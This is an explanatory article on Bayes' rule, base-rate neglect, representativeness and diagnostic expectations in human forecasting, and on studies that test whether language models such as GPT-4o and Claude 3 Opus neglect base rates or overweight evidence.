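# Do Language Models Exaggerate Diagnostic Evidence as Human Forecasters Do?

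## Bayes' rule, likelihood ratios and how a language model gives a probability

People asked to guess whether a quiet, bookish man is a librarian or a salesman tend to answer "librarian" because he fits their picture of one, even though there are far more salesmen. Psychologists call this judging by representativeness, and people who do it often give telling evidence more weight than the laws of probability allow. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce probability judgments too, and researchers have begun to ask whether the models make the same error and, if so, for the same reason.

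*Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) contains a well-known earlier version of this example. It describes "Steve", a shy and tidy man with little interest in people, and asks how people would rank the chances that he is a farmer, salesman, airline pilot, librarian or physician. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that the number of librarians in the population has a large effect on how probable it is that Steve is a librarian, but no effect on how much he resembles one.

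### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule combines these two considerations, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds set the probability that a hypothesis is true against the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a room holds 100 male librarians and 900 salesmen, also men, and someone picks one of them at random. The probability that he is a librarian is 10%. This is the base rate, or prior, which is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence at hand. Now suppose the description "quiet and bookish" fits 60% of the librarians and 15% of the salesmen. The description is four times as probable if the man is a librarian as if he is a salesman, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 4 gives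 odds of 4 to 9, which is a posterior probability of 4 in 13, or about 31%.

A head count gives the same answer. Sixty librarians and 135 salesmen fit the description, and 60 out of 195 is 31%. So the description has roughly tripled the probability that the man is a librarian, but he is still more likely to be a salesman.

Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from one. A ratio of 1/4 counts against a hypothesis as strongly as a ratio of 4 supports it. A ratio of exactly one leaves the odds unchanged, as might happen when we learn that the man owns a telephone. The ratio depends on how often the evidence occurs in both groups, so a description that fits 60% of librarians is worthless as evidence if it also fits 60% of salesmen.

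Likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence multiply. Tversky and Kahneman describe an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third another, either mostly red or mostly white. Each red ball drawn is twice as probable if red is the majority, and each white ball half as probable. With even prior odds, a sample of 4 red and 1 white gives odds of 8 to 1 that red is the majority. A sample of 12 red and 8 white gives 16 to 1, despite its lower share of red, because the odds depend on how many more reds than whites were drawn, which is four here and three in the first sample. Multiplying is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. If two neighbours report that a man is shy, but one heard it from the other, their reports are one piece of evidence and the likelihood ratio should be applied only once.

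### Calibration and the Brier score

Bayes' rule concerns how a belief should change, while much research on forecasting compares forecasts with outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if events he gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score measures accuracy more generally. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% for rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who says 50% every day scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

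A forecaster can do well on these measures and still weigh evidence incorrectly. For example, three forecasters could be told whether each of the 1,000 men in the same room fits the description, and then asked for the probability that he is a librarian.

| Forecaster | Forecast if the man fits | Forecast if he does not | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 31% | 5% | 10% | 0.080 |
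| Ignores the description | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Exaggerates the description | 45% | 1.5% | 10% | 0.084 |

All three forecasters give probabilities that average 10%, the share of the men who are librarians. The forecaster who ignores the description is perfectly calibrated, because he says 10% every time, yet he has treated a likelihood ratio of 4 as if it were 1. The exaggeration of the other forecaster shows up when his forecasts are sorted by size, since only 31% of the men to whom he gave 45% are librarians. He still gets a better Brier score than the forecaster who ignores the evidence, so a respectable score does not rule out exaggeration. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, therefore treat calibration as separate from the criterion that matters most here, which is whether beliefs move as Bayes' rule requires.

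### What a language model computes

A large language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next token in a text. Most tokens are words or parts of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives the example of "The study found that", after which a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women" and 5% on "men", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The program selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probabilities come from training on trillions of tokens of existing text, during which an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

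A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write, including the question, any instructions and any documents or examples. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, either on selected examples or with rewards for desirable answers. A reasoning model learns in training to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without these steps immediately answers "sugar cube", while a reasoning model first lists a pencil and a candle as candidates.

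### Three ways of reading a probability

A language model's built-in probabilities are for words, so a researcher who wants the probability of a hypothesis, such as that the man is a librarian, needs a procedure for getting it. Psychologists call such a procedure elicitation, whether it is used with people or models.

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it to write one. A prompt in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for the probability that the model's own guess is correct and adds, "Give ONLY the probability, no other words or explanation." A short program then extracts a number between 0 and 1 from each reply and discards replies without one. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) instead uses a scale from 1 to 10 with verbal labels and converts the result to a probability. Human forecasters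 also answer with written numbers, so the comparison with people is fairly direct.

If a researcher asks a model for the prior and then for the posterior in the same conversation, the prompt for the posterior includes the prior it gave, and the model may write a posterior that fits that earlier answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) avoids this by asking for the prior and the posterior in separate calls.

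A second procedure skips the written number and uses the next-token probabilities themselves. The researcher puts a statement to the model, asks whether it is true or false, and looks at the probabilities of the two words at the place where the answer would begin. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* computes

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If the model puts 24% on "True" and 6% on "False", with the other 70% on tokens that answer neither way, its probability for "True" is taken as 24/30, or 80%. When an answer is several tokens long, the researcher has to combine the tokens' probabilities by multiplying or averaging them, and the choice affects the result.

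This number is the probability that certain words come next, and it can be low for reasons unrelated to the facts. A model might spread its probability over "librarian", "a librarian" and "archivist", so a researcher who reads only the first would get too low a figure. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) use token probabilities in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether these accurately represent the beliefs that would guide a model's actions. The figure also depends on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) study open models with up to 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and show that the same answer gets a different token probability after a bare question than after a prompt that also asks for a confidence rating.

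Researchers can also estimate the probability by asking the model the same question many times and counting its answers. If it answers "librarian" in 31 of 100 separate runs and "salesman" in the other 69, the estimated probability of "librarian" is 31%. The answers vary because the program usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the draw uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most probable token. At 0.5, the program in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a 31% chance of "librarian" falls to about 17%. At zero, the model would in principle answer "salesman" every time. A share of repeated answers therefore means little unless the study reports the temperature. It also has a sampling error, with a standard error of about 5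 percentage points for 31 answers out of 100.

For a one-word answer at a temperature of 1, counting answers over repeated runs should give roughly the same result as reading the token probabilities, since the count estimates those probabilities. The two can differ for a reasoning model because each run produces its own chain of thought. The token probabilities at the end of a run depend on that run's chain, while the count averages over many chains. Written numbers can differ further, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports only a weak relation between them and token probabilities. So a finding that "the model" puts too much weight on some piece of evidence initially applies only to the measure used. *BASIL* (2025), a method for testing whether models shift their estimates to agree with the user, cautiously treats the numbers as observable outputs that need not match any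 internal state.

### The true likelihood ratio and the model's own

To judge whether an answer is exaggerated, a researcher needs a correct answer to compare it with. When the researcher designs the process that generates the evidence, as with the urn, the true likelihood ratio follows from the design and Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior. Filbry and colleagues note that studies without such a process have to build their benchmark from the model's own quantities. Most everyday questions lack such a process. For example, no census records how many librarians are quiet.

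*BASIL* illustrates the second benchmark. The researcher asks the model for its prior, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and its posterior. Bayes' rule turns the first three answers into an implied posterior, which the researcher compares with the model's stated posterior. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) makes the same comparison for people and for models. Imran and colleagues apply the idea to token probabilities. They calculate the likelihood ratio from the probabilities that the model gives to the text of the evidence under each of two rival hypotheses. The odds form of Bayes' rule suits this method well because it needs only those two hypotheses, not a full list of every possible hypothesis.

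The two benchmarks can give opposite verdicts on the same answer. Suppose a model gives a 57% probability that the man in the room is a librarian, when the correct figure is 31%. If it also writes that "quiet and bookish" fits 60% of librarians and 5% of salesmen, its likelihood ratio is 12 and the posterior odds are 12 to 9, or 57%. The model has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong estimate for salesmen. A second model might correctly put the shares at 60% and 15% but still answer 57%, in which case its error is in weighing the evidence. Both answers are equally far from the one the true ratio gives, so the models' own stated shares are needed to tell the two errors apart. But a study that used only those shares would pass the first model, however wrong its estimate for salesmen.

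The model's own numbers can also be hard to use. A model that writes 0% for the share of salesmen who fit the description has given an infinite likelihood ratio, so the prior makes no difference unless it is zero. More basically, the numbers must obey the rules of probability. Filbry and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts 0.6 on one outcome and 0.5 on the only alternative. Anyone could sell it a bet on each outcome for a total of 1.10 and pay out exactly 1 whichever happened. It makes little sense to ask whether such an agent weighs evidence correctly until its probabilities are consistent.

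A study with neither benchmark can still check the direction of a change. Jhang describes someone who sees wet ground and open umbrellas, infers that it has rained, and then hears that a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby. The news should make rain less probable, but nobody can say by how many percentage points. The sentence pairs in Jhang's study are labelled only for direction, so Jhang does not claim that models update too much or too little.

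## Representativeness, base-rate neglect and overreaction as separate errors

Someone who gives the man in the room a 57% chance of being a librarian, when Bayes' rule gives 31%, may have given too little weight to the 900 salesmen or too much to the description. Psychologists have often attributed both errors to representativeness. While that term meant little more than resemblance, nobody could say exactly which error it should produce. Economists defined it precisely in the 2010s. When they apply their definition to new evidence, the person in their model exaggerates the evidence but still gives the prior its full weight.

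### From resemblance to a ratio

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1972 that people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles the population or process it comes from. In 1973 they extended the idea to predictions about individuals, with an experiment in which participants read descriptions of lawyers and engineers. According to *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019), Kahneman and Tversky thought that participants made little use of the base rates because they judged how representative each description was of the two professions.

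Resemblance has no natural unit, however. Tversky and Kahneman came closer to one in 1983, when they wrote that "an attribute is representative of a class if it is very diagnostic". They meant that the attribute is much more frequent in that class than in a relevant reference class. The economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer turned this wording into a formula in 2010, and Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, applied it to beliefs about groups. The representativeness of a trait t for a group G, relative to a comparison group −G, is

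Pr(t | G) / Pr(t | −G)

*Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017) measures how representative a trait is of a group with a likelihood ratio, which is the trait's share in the group divided by its share in a comparison group. Its example is the belief that the Irish are red-headed. Only about 10% of them are, but the share in the world as a whole is about 1%, which gives a ratio of 10. The theory is that traits with high ratios come to mind first, so people overestimate how common they are. In one version of the formula, a person in effect multiplies the true share of each trait by its ratio raised to a power, theta, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A theta of zero gives the true shares. The last column below shows what a theta of 0.5 would do to the paper's approximate figures.

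| Hair colour | Share of the Irish | Share of the world | Ratio | Believed share of the Irish (theta = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | 1% | 10 | 23% |
| Blond or light brown | 40% | 14% | 2.9 | 49% |
| Dark brown | 50% | 85% | 0.6 | 28% |

The believed shares are wrong, but they reflect a real difference, since red hair is more common in Ireland than elsewhere. Psychologists call this the "kernel of truth" in a stereotype. The error is worst when two groups are similar and differ mainly in a rare trait. For example, people think of Floridians as old, although only about 17% are over 65 and the state's age distribution is close to that of the whole United States. The over-65 bracket is where Florida differs most from the rest of the country.

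The error also depends on the comparison group. Red hair would no longer distinguish the Irish if they were compared with the Scots, and Bordalo and colleagues suggest that "Catholic" would be a more plausible stereotype.

This error is different from mistaking the share of red-haired people who are Irish for the share of the Irish who have red hair, though the two are easy to confuse. Because the Irish are a tiny part of the world's population, they make up a very small share of red-haired people. Someone who mixed up the two shares would therefore underestimate how many Irish people have red hair, whereas the stereotype leads people to overestimate it.

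*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ratio to outputs about American political parties from GPT-4, Llama 3 and other models of 2023 and 2024.

### Separate weights for the prior and the evidence

Base-rate neglect has a formula of its own. It comes from an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 to describe how people combine a prior with evidence:

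log posterior odds = b × log prior odds + c × log likelihood ratio

Without the logarithms, the judge raises the prior odds to the power b and the likelihood ratio to the power c, then multiplies the two. Bayes' rule sets both weights at one. Base-rate neglect means that b is below one, and at b = 0 the judge ignores the base rate. The judge over-infers from the evidence if c is above one and under-infers if it is below one. Benjamin and colleagues report that both weights average below one in urn experiments, where researchers can vary the prior and the evidence separately.

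Different pairs of weights can produce the same answer, so a single answer is not enough to identify them. A judge with b = 0.5 and c = 1 gives the man in the room a 57% chance of being a librarian, because the prior odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3 and the likelihood ratio of 4 turns them into 4 to 3. A judge who uses the prior correctly (b = 1) but overweights the description (c = 1.79) also gives 57%, as does one who ignores the prior (b = 0) and hardly uses the description (c of about 0.2). Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, make this point about much of the earlier research. They measured both weights in the same people and found no clear relation between how much a person neglected base rates and how well that person used evidence.

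### Diagnostic expectations

The definition of representativeness extends from groups to beliefs about any uncertain event. People who hear "Irish" think of the hair colours that being Irish makes more likely. Similarly, someone who hears the description of the man in the room may think of the profession that it makes more likely, compared with what they believed before hearing it. Bordalo and colleagues call the resulting beliefs diagnostic expectations.

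The description raises the probability of "librarian" from 10% to 31%, a ratio of about 3.1, and lowers that of "salesman" from 90% to 69%, a ratio of about 0.8. A diagnostic judge multiplies each correct posterior by its ratio to the power theta and rescales. In odds form this is

distorted odds = posterior odds × (posterior odds / prior odds)^theta

By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds divided by the prior odds are simply the likelihood ratio. Substituting it gives

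distorted odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1 + theta)

In Grether's equation this judge has an evidence weight of 1 + theta and a prior weight of one, so by this measure he over-infers but does not neglect the base rate. The table shows the probability of "librarian" that each error produces on its own, given the same description and three different mixes of librarians and salesmen in the room.

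| Judge | 10% librarians | 50% librarians | 90% librarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 31% | 80% | 97% |
| Diagnostic, theta = 0.5 (c = 1.5) | 47% | 89% | 99% |
| Base-rate neglect, b = 0.5 | 57% | 80% | 92% |
| Under-inference, c = 0.5 | 18% | 67% | 95% |

When few of the men in the room are librarians, the diagnostic judge and the judge who neglects the base rate both give answers that are too high. When half are librarians, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and stay 1 to 1 when raised to any power, so base-rate neglect has no effect and only over-inference distorts the answer. When most are librarians, the diagnostic judge's answer is still too high, but the other judge's is too low because he discounts a base rate that favours the man being a librarian.

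An experiment with only one kind of base rate can therefore mislead. A researcher who assumed that b was one would compute an evidence weight of 1.79 for the base-rate neglecter in the first room and 0.21 in the last. The researcher would then report strong over-inference in the first room and strong under-inference in the last, even though the neglecter weighs evidence perfectly. Benjamin and colleagues warn about this and suspect that some published findings of over-inference are really base-rate neglect.

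*Stereotypes*, by Bordalo and other economists, adds to the confusion over the term. It presents its model as an explanation of base-rate neglect, by which it means the familiar tendency to overestimate the probability of disease after a positive medical test. Its example is a disease that affects 5% of people, with a test that detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. The correct probability of disease after a positive result is 49%. A theta of 0.5 gives 80% and a prior weight of 0.5 gives 81%, so we couldn't tell from a doctor's answer to this question which explanation is right.

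The answer after a negative result could distinguish the two errors. The correct probability of disease is then 0.6%. The diagnostic judge says 0.2% and is too reassured, while a judge with a prior weight of 0.5 says 2.4%. A judge who ignored the base rate completely would say nearly 10%, making the patient seem more likely to be ill after a negative test than before it. Bordalo and colleagues point out that beliefs can never move in the wrong direction like this in their model. In 2016 they knew of no experiment that tested this, but Benjamin and colleagues later identified some apparent cases in older data on biased coins, where supporting evidence left people less sure of a hypothesis with a prior probability of 90%.

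The model leaves the choice of comparison group open. For a medical test, *Stereotypes* compares people who test positive with people who test negative, while *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* compares them with people who have not taken the test. Similarly, the man in the room could be compared with men who do not fit the description or with all the men. If the comparison is with men who do not fit, the same theta of 0.5 gives 56% instead of 47%, almost exactly the answer from base-rate neglect. The prior weight is still one under either choice, because the prior odds cancel out of the comparison. But a researcher who estimates theta from a single answer has to choose the comparison group first.

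### News and forecasts

Most forecasts are of quantities, such as next year's inflation, and there the same idea takes a simpler form. Bordalo and colleagues show that if the quantity follows a standard kind of random process with normally distributed shocks, then

diagnostic forecast = rational forecast + theta × latest revision of the rational forecast

Suppose good news raises the rational forecast of economic growth from 2% to 3%. With a theta of 0.5, the diagnostic forecaster forecasts 3.5%. If no further news arrives, his next forecast falls to 3%, because the revision he exaggerated is no longer recent.

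The size of the overreaction depends on how long shocks last. If 80% of a shock carries over into the next period, a one-point surprise moves the rational forecast by 0.8 points and the diagnostic forecast by 1.2. If nothing carries over, neither forecast moves. This distinguishes diagnostic expectations from simply projecting the latest figure forward, which would cause errors even when shocks don't persist. Afrouzi and co-authors later tested the effect of persistence in a laboratory experiment.

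Researchers can look for overreaction in real forecasts without knowing what the rational forecast was. They use an error-revision regression, which relates the error of a forecast (outcome minus forecast) to its latest revision:

error = constant + slope × revision

A forecaster who uses information correctly should have a slope of zero, because he knows his revision and could have used it to remove any predictable error. A positive slope indicates underreaction, meaning that after he raises a forecast, the outcome tends to be higher still. A negative slope indicates overreaction. In the growth example, the forecaster raised his forecast by 1.5 points when he should have raised it by 1, so his forecast will be 0.5 points too high on average and the slope is −1/3.

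In 2015 Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko ran this regression on the consensus, or average, of professional inflation forecasts and found underreaction. In 2020 Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer ran it on individual forecasters and mostly found overreaction. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) describes such overreaction as widespread in individual economic forecasts.

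Both findings can be true of the same people. Suppose many economists expect inflation of 2%, but it will be 4%. Each gets a private reading that is accurate on average but so noisy that the best forecast moves only halfway towards it. The readings average 4%, so if every economist responds correctly, the consensus rises to 3%. This is too low even though nobody has made a mistake, because the noise cancels out in the average but each economist sees only one reading. With a theta of 0.5, they would move three quarters of the way and the consensus would reach 3.5%, which is still too low. Over many years, the regression would then give a slope of −1/3 for each economist and +1/3 for the consensus. Only the individual slope shows how a person handles news. Similarly, a slope calculated from the average forecast of several language models may not show how any one of them handles news.

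A consensus can still overreact. Bordalo and colleagues examined how about 40 financial institutions forecast the credit spread between 1999 and 2014. The spread is the extra interest that companies with a middling credit rating pay compared with the US government. When the spread had been one point higher over the past year, it was on average 0.39 points higher over the next year, but the consensus forecast was 0.65 points higher. The forecasters expected high or low spreads to last longer than they did. The economists acknowledge that their sample of 64 quarters is too small for a stringent test.

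Stock analysts both underreact and overreact to information, depending on how far ahead they forecast. In *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, Ke (2024) matched analysts' earnings forecasts to the text of more than 1.1 million of their reports. Ke first estimated how the text predicted revisions, then ran the error-revision regression separately for different topics. In short-term forecasts, the analysts underreacted to information on five of the six topics, all except corporate management. In long-term forecasts, they overreacted to news about business operations, management and the wider economy, but not significantly to news about profits. Ke tentatively suggests that analysts overreact to information that comes as a story, since reports on those three topics contain fewer numbers. The method assumes that the text captures whatever moved the forecast, which is a strong assumption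 because analysts also know things they do not write down.

The type of question may matter as much as the type of person. In a laboratory experiment, Fan and colleagues gave people the same signals and asked some questions about the underlying state and others about future outcomes. People underreacted when they inferred the state and overreacted when they revised their forecasts of the outcome. A value of theta measured in forecasts may therefore not apply to problems like the one about the librarian. Economists usually estimate theta in the setting where they mean to use it. *Real Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets theta from the forecast errors of managers of listed American firms and then uses it to model booms and busts in lending.

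### Weak and strong evidence

Diagnostic expectations with a fixed theta give evidence the same weight, 1 + theta, whether it is weak or strong. Data from a card experiment contradict this. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks at random. One deck had extra diamonds and the other had the same number of extra spades. Participants saw one card and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. Both decks were equally likely beforehand, so base-rate neglect could not affect the answers.

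The economists used 16 strengths of evidence, from decks that were almost evenly split to decks with about 95% of one suit. Earlier experiments of this kind had hardly ever used decks less lopsided than 60 to 40. People over-inferred from the weak evidence and under-inferred from the strong. With the weakest evidence they answered as if it were about twice as strong as it was. The economists measure strength by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the perceived strength that best fits the answers is

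perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The table gives the answers that this formula implies for four decks.

| Share of the deck's main suit | Likelihood ratio | Correct answer | Typical answer | Evidence weight (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 1.1 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 61% | 1.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

These people switched from overreacting to underreacting when about 64% of the deck was one suit, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. At the ratio of 4 in the librarian example, they would have updated too little, whereas a diagnostic judge would update too much.

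Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern without representativeness. They suggest that people know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they sensibly pull their estimates towards the strength that evidence usually has. This leads them to overestimate the strength of weak evidence and underestimate that of strong evidence. If imprecision is the cause, people with less precise estimates should show more of both errors. Consistent with this, the pattern was stronger among participants who scored badly on a short reasoning test and among those whose answers varied more, and it faded with practice.

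In the published version, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) added an experiment with priors of 25% and 33% as well as 50%. They found modest base-rate neglect there, but people still overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. They also asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and in options on the American stock market also moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little near the end.

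Defenders of representativeness can reply that their theory concerns what comes to mind, and a deck of 1,665 cards may bring nothing to mind. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo and colleagues argue that judging a coin from a record of its tosses is a different mental task from recalling what the Irish look like, because the person has to work out a distribution instead of remembering one. This is a fair point about the card experiment, but it hardly applies to the basketball fans, who knew the game well. Both explanations may also be partly right. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) proposes that people first attend to whatever is most salient and then process it imprecisely, and its model predicts overreaction in complex environments.

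### Telling representativeness from other errors

An excessive answer is weak evidence for representativeness, since many other errors can produce one. A useful experiment varies the base rate and the likelihood ratio separately, and includes a base rate of 50% and some worthless evidence. If we learn only that the man in the room owns a telephone, a diagnostic judge stays at 10% for "librarian", because the likelihood ratio is one, and one raised to any power is still one. A judge with a prior weight of 0.5 goes up to 25%. The evidence also needs to range from very weak to very strong, because over-inference that appears only when the evidence is weak fits imprecise perception just as well. An evidence weight that stays above one at a likelihood ratio of 4 or 19 would better support representativeness.

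The most distinctive prediction of representativeness is that people's judgments of a group depend on which group they compare it with. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by showing people 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. For some participants, the boys wore the same mix of colours. For others, blue shirts replaced the boys' green ones, so only girls wore green. The picture disappeared after 15 seconds, and participants answered a few unrelated questions before saying which colour had been most common in each group. When the groups matched, 35% chose the less common colour. When that colour appeared in only one group, 46% did, although the girls' shirts were the same in both conditions. Neither base-rate neglect nor uncertainty about the strength of evidence would predict this difference. The experiment had 301 participants. Across six samples with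 similar designs, the effect varied considerably and was in the predicted direction in five. A researcher could run the same test on a language model by giving it two written lists, asking about one and changing only the other.

Errors should also depend on the ratio, not just the size of the group. Suppose a forecaster estimates that 22% of the Irish have red hair. He may be overestimating the trait because it is distinctive, or he may be hedging by moving every answer towards an equal split of a third each. His estimate for light hair would help distinguish the two, since hedging would lower it from the true 40% to about 37%, while representativeness with a theta of 0.5 would raise it to 49%. In forecasts of a series of numbers, the equivalent check is whether overreaction grows with the true persistence of the series and disappears when the series has no persistence.

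In questions about real people, representativeness can also distort the likelihood ratio before anyone uses it. If 60% of librarians and 15% of salesmen are quiet and bookish, a language model that exaggerated the difference with a theta of 0.5 would put the shares at 81% and 6%, and its likelihood ratio would be about 14 instead of 4. Its evidence weight could still be exactly one when measured against its own estimates, so a test for representativeness also has to compare those estimates with the real shares.

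## Base rates against personal descriptions and test results

Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 experiment with lawyers and engineers is still the standard test of base-rate neglect, and researchers have given several versions of it to language models. Some participants learned that a set of 100 descriptions covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, while others learned the reverse. Both groups read the same descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men, Jack, is a careful, conservative father of four who has no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

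Nobody knows what share of engineers or lawyers would fit this description, but the experiment works without that figure. The prior odds that Jack is an engineer are 7 to 3 in one group and 3 to 7 in the other. Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same likelihood ratio, which cancels when we divide one group's posterior odds by the other's:

(7/3) / (3/7) = 49/9 = 5.44

Whatever the description, the odds should be 5.44 times as high with 70 engineers as with 30. A judge with a prior weight of b produces a ratio of 5.44 to the power b, so

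b = log(observed ratio) / log(5.44)

The evidence weight c cancels along with the likelihood ratio, so the experiment measures how much weight people give the base rate but not how much they give the description.

*Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024) averages the original results with those of later replications, which Jonathan Koehler reviewed in 1996. When the description suggested an engineer, people gave the person an 81% probability of being an engineer if the set contained 70 engineers, and 67% if it contained 30. The odds in the two cases differ by a factor of about 2, which makes the prior weight about 0.4. The weight was nearly the same for descriptions that suggested a lawyer, and it was 0.48 for uninformative ones. So people used the base rates, but gave them less than half the weight they should have. These are averages, so some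 participants may have ignored the base rates while others used them in full.

### Questions that supply every number

Li and Rui ran three tests on language models in July and August 2024, each with less information than the one before. The 15 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the best at the time but are now well behind newer models.

Their "structured" test consists of 16 probability questions adapted from psychology experiments. In one, a person is attacked at night in a city where 15% of people are at least 185 cm tall. A witness who judges height correctly 80% of the time says the attacker was that tall. The prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability that the witness is right is 41%. The five strongest models answered this question correctly 96% of the time on average, and the six weakest 11% of the time. In earlier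 experiments, fewer than 35% of people answered it correctly.

The strongest models apparently did badly, scoring 39%, on a version with a second witness, who is right 70% of the time and says that the attacker was shorter. But the published answer key gives 41% as the correct answer here too, while Bayes' rule gives 23% if the witnesses err independently. The low score may be due more to an error in the key than to errors by the models.

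### The Jason test

Li and Rui's "semi-structured" test is a new version of the lawyer-engineer experiment. The prompt describes a study of 100 successful professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, or the other way round. It then describes one of them, Jason, and the model estimates the probability that he is a computer scientist. The prior odds are 3 to 1 in one version and 1 to 3 in the other, so the posterior odds should differ by a factor of 9.

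Li and Rui used three descriptions of Jason. In the bland one, he is able, motivated and popular with colleagues. In the second, he enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles and dislikes drawing and writing. In the third, he is imaginative and emotional, likes reading and travel, and is not very technical. They asked each model each question at least 300 times, in separate conversations, and averaged the answers. The table gives the ratio of the posterior odds, with the implied prior weight in brackets.

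| | Bland description | Suggests computer science | Suggests humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 9 (1) | 9 (1) | 9 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 (1.00) | 1.25 (0.10) | 1.04 (0.02) |
| GPT-4 | 9.0 (1.00) | 1.18 (0.08) | 1.02 (0.01) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.9 (0.99) | 1.68 (0.24) | 1.29 (0.12) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.4 (0.84) | 2.58 (0.43) | 1.28 (0.11) |
| Mistral Large | 3.0 (0.50) | 1.62 (0.22) | 1.00 (0.00) |
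| Llama 3 70B | 9.0 (1.00) | 1.52 (0.19) | 1.60 (0.21) |
| People (correct ratio 5.44) | 2.25 (0.48) | 2.02 (0.42) | 1.99 (0.41) |

For the coding enthusiast, GPT-4o's average answer was 78% when 75 of the professors were computer scientists and 74% when only 25 were. Li and Rui repeated the questions enough times for each average to be within 2.5 points of the model's true mean, with 99% confidence. Even if the first average were 2.5 points too low and the second 2.5 points too high, GPT-4o's prior weight would be below 0.25.

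The models used base rates better than people did when the description was bland, and mostly worse when it was stereotyped. People gave the base rate about the same weight in all three cases, but GPT-4o's weight fell from 1 to 0.1 or less, so no single value of b describes it. A model can also get the right answer with the bland description by copying the percentage from the prompt, which makes GPT-4o's perfect score there less impressive. Most of these models seem to have copied the base rate when the description was uninformative and otherwise answered from the description alone. Li and Rui similarly find two modes of judgment in the same models, one that follows Bayes' rule and one that relies on similarity.

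### How strongly the models weighed the description

The Jason test is good evidence of base-rate neglect, which is different from exaggerating the evidence, though people often describe such results that way. GPT-4o's answer of 78% would be correct if the description of the coding enthusiast had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and its answer of 74% would be correct if the ratio were 8.5. The description was the same both times, so at least one answer is wrong, but this doesn't show whether the description generally moved the model's estimates too far.

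We can estimate how far the description moved the model. The two prior odds, 3 and 1/3, multiply to one, so they cancel in the geometric mean of the two posterior odds, leaving only the effect of the description. For GPT-4o this mean is 3.2. If the true likelihood ratio is 3.2, the model's evidence weight is one. If the true ratio is 10, the weight is 0.5 and the model under-inferred. If it is 1.8, the weight is about 2 and the model over-inferred. Nobody has surveyed the hobbies of successful professors in the two fields, so we don't know the true ratio.

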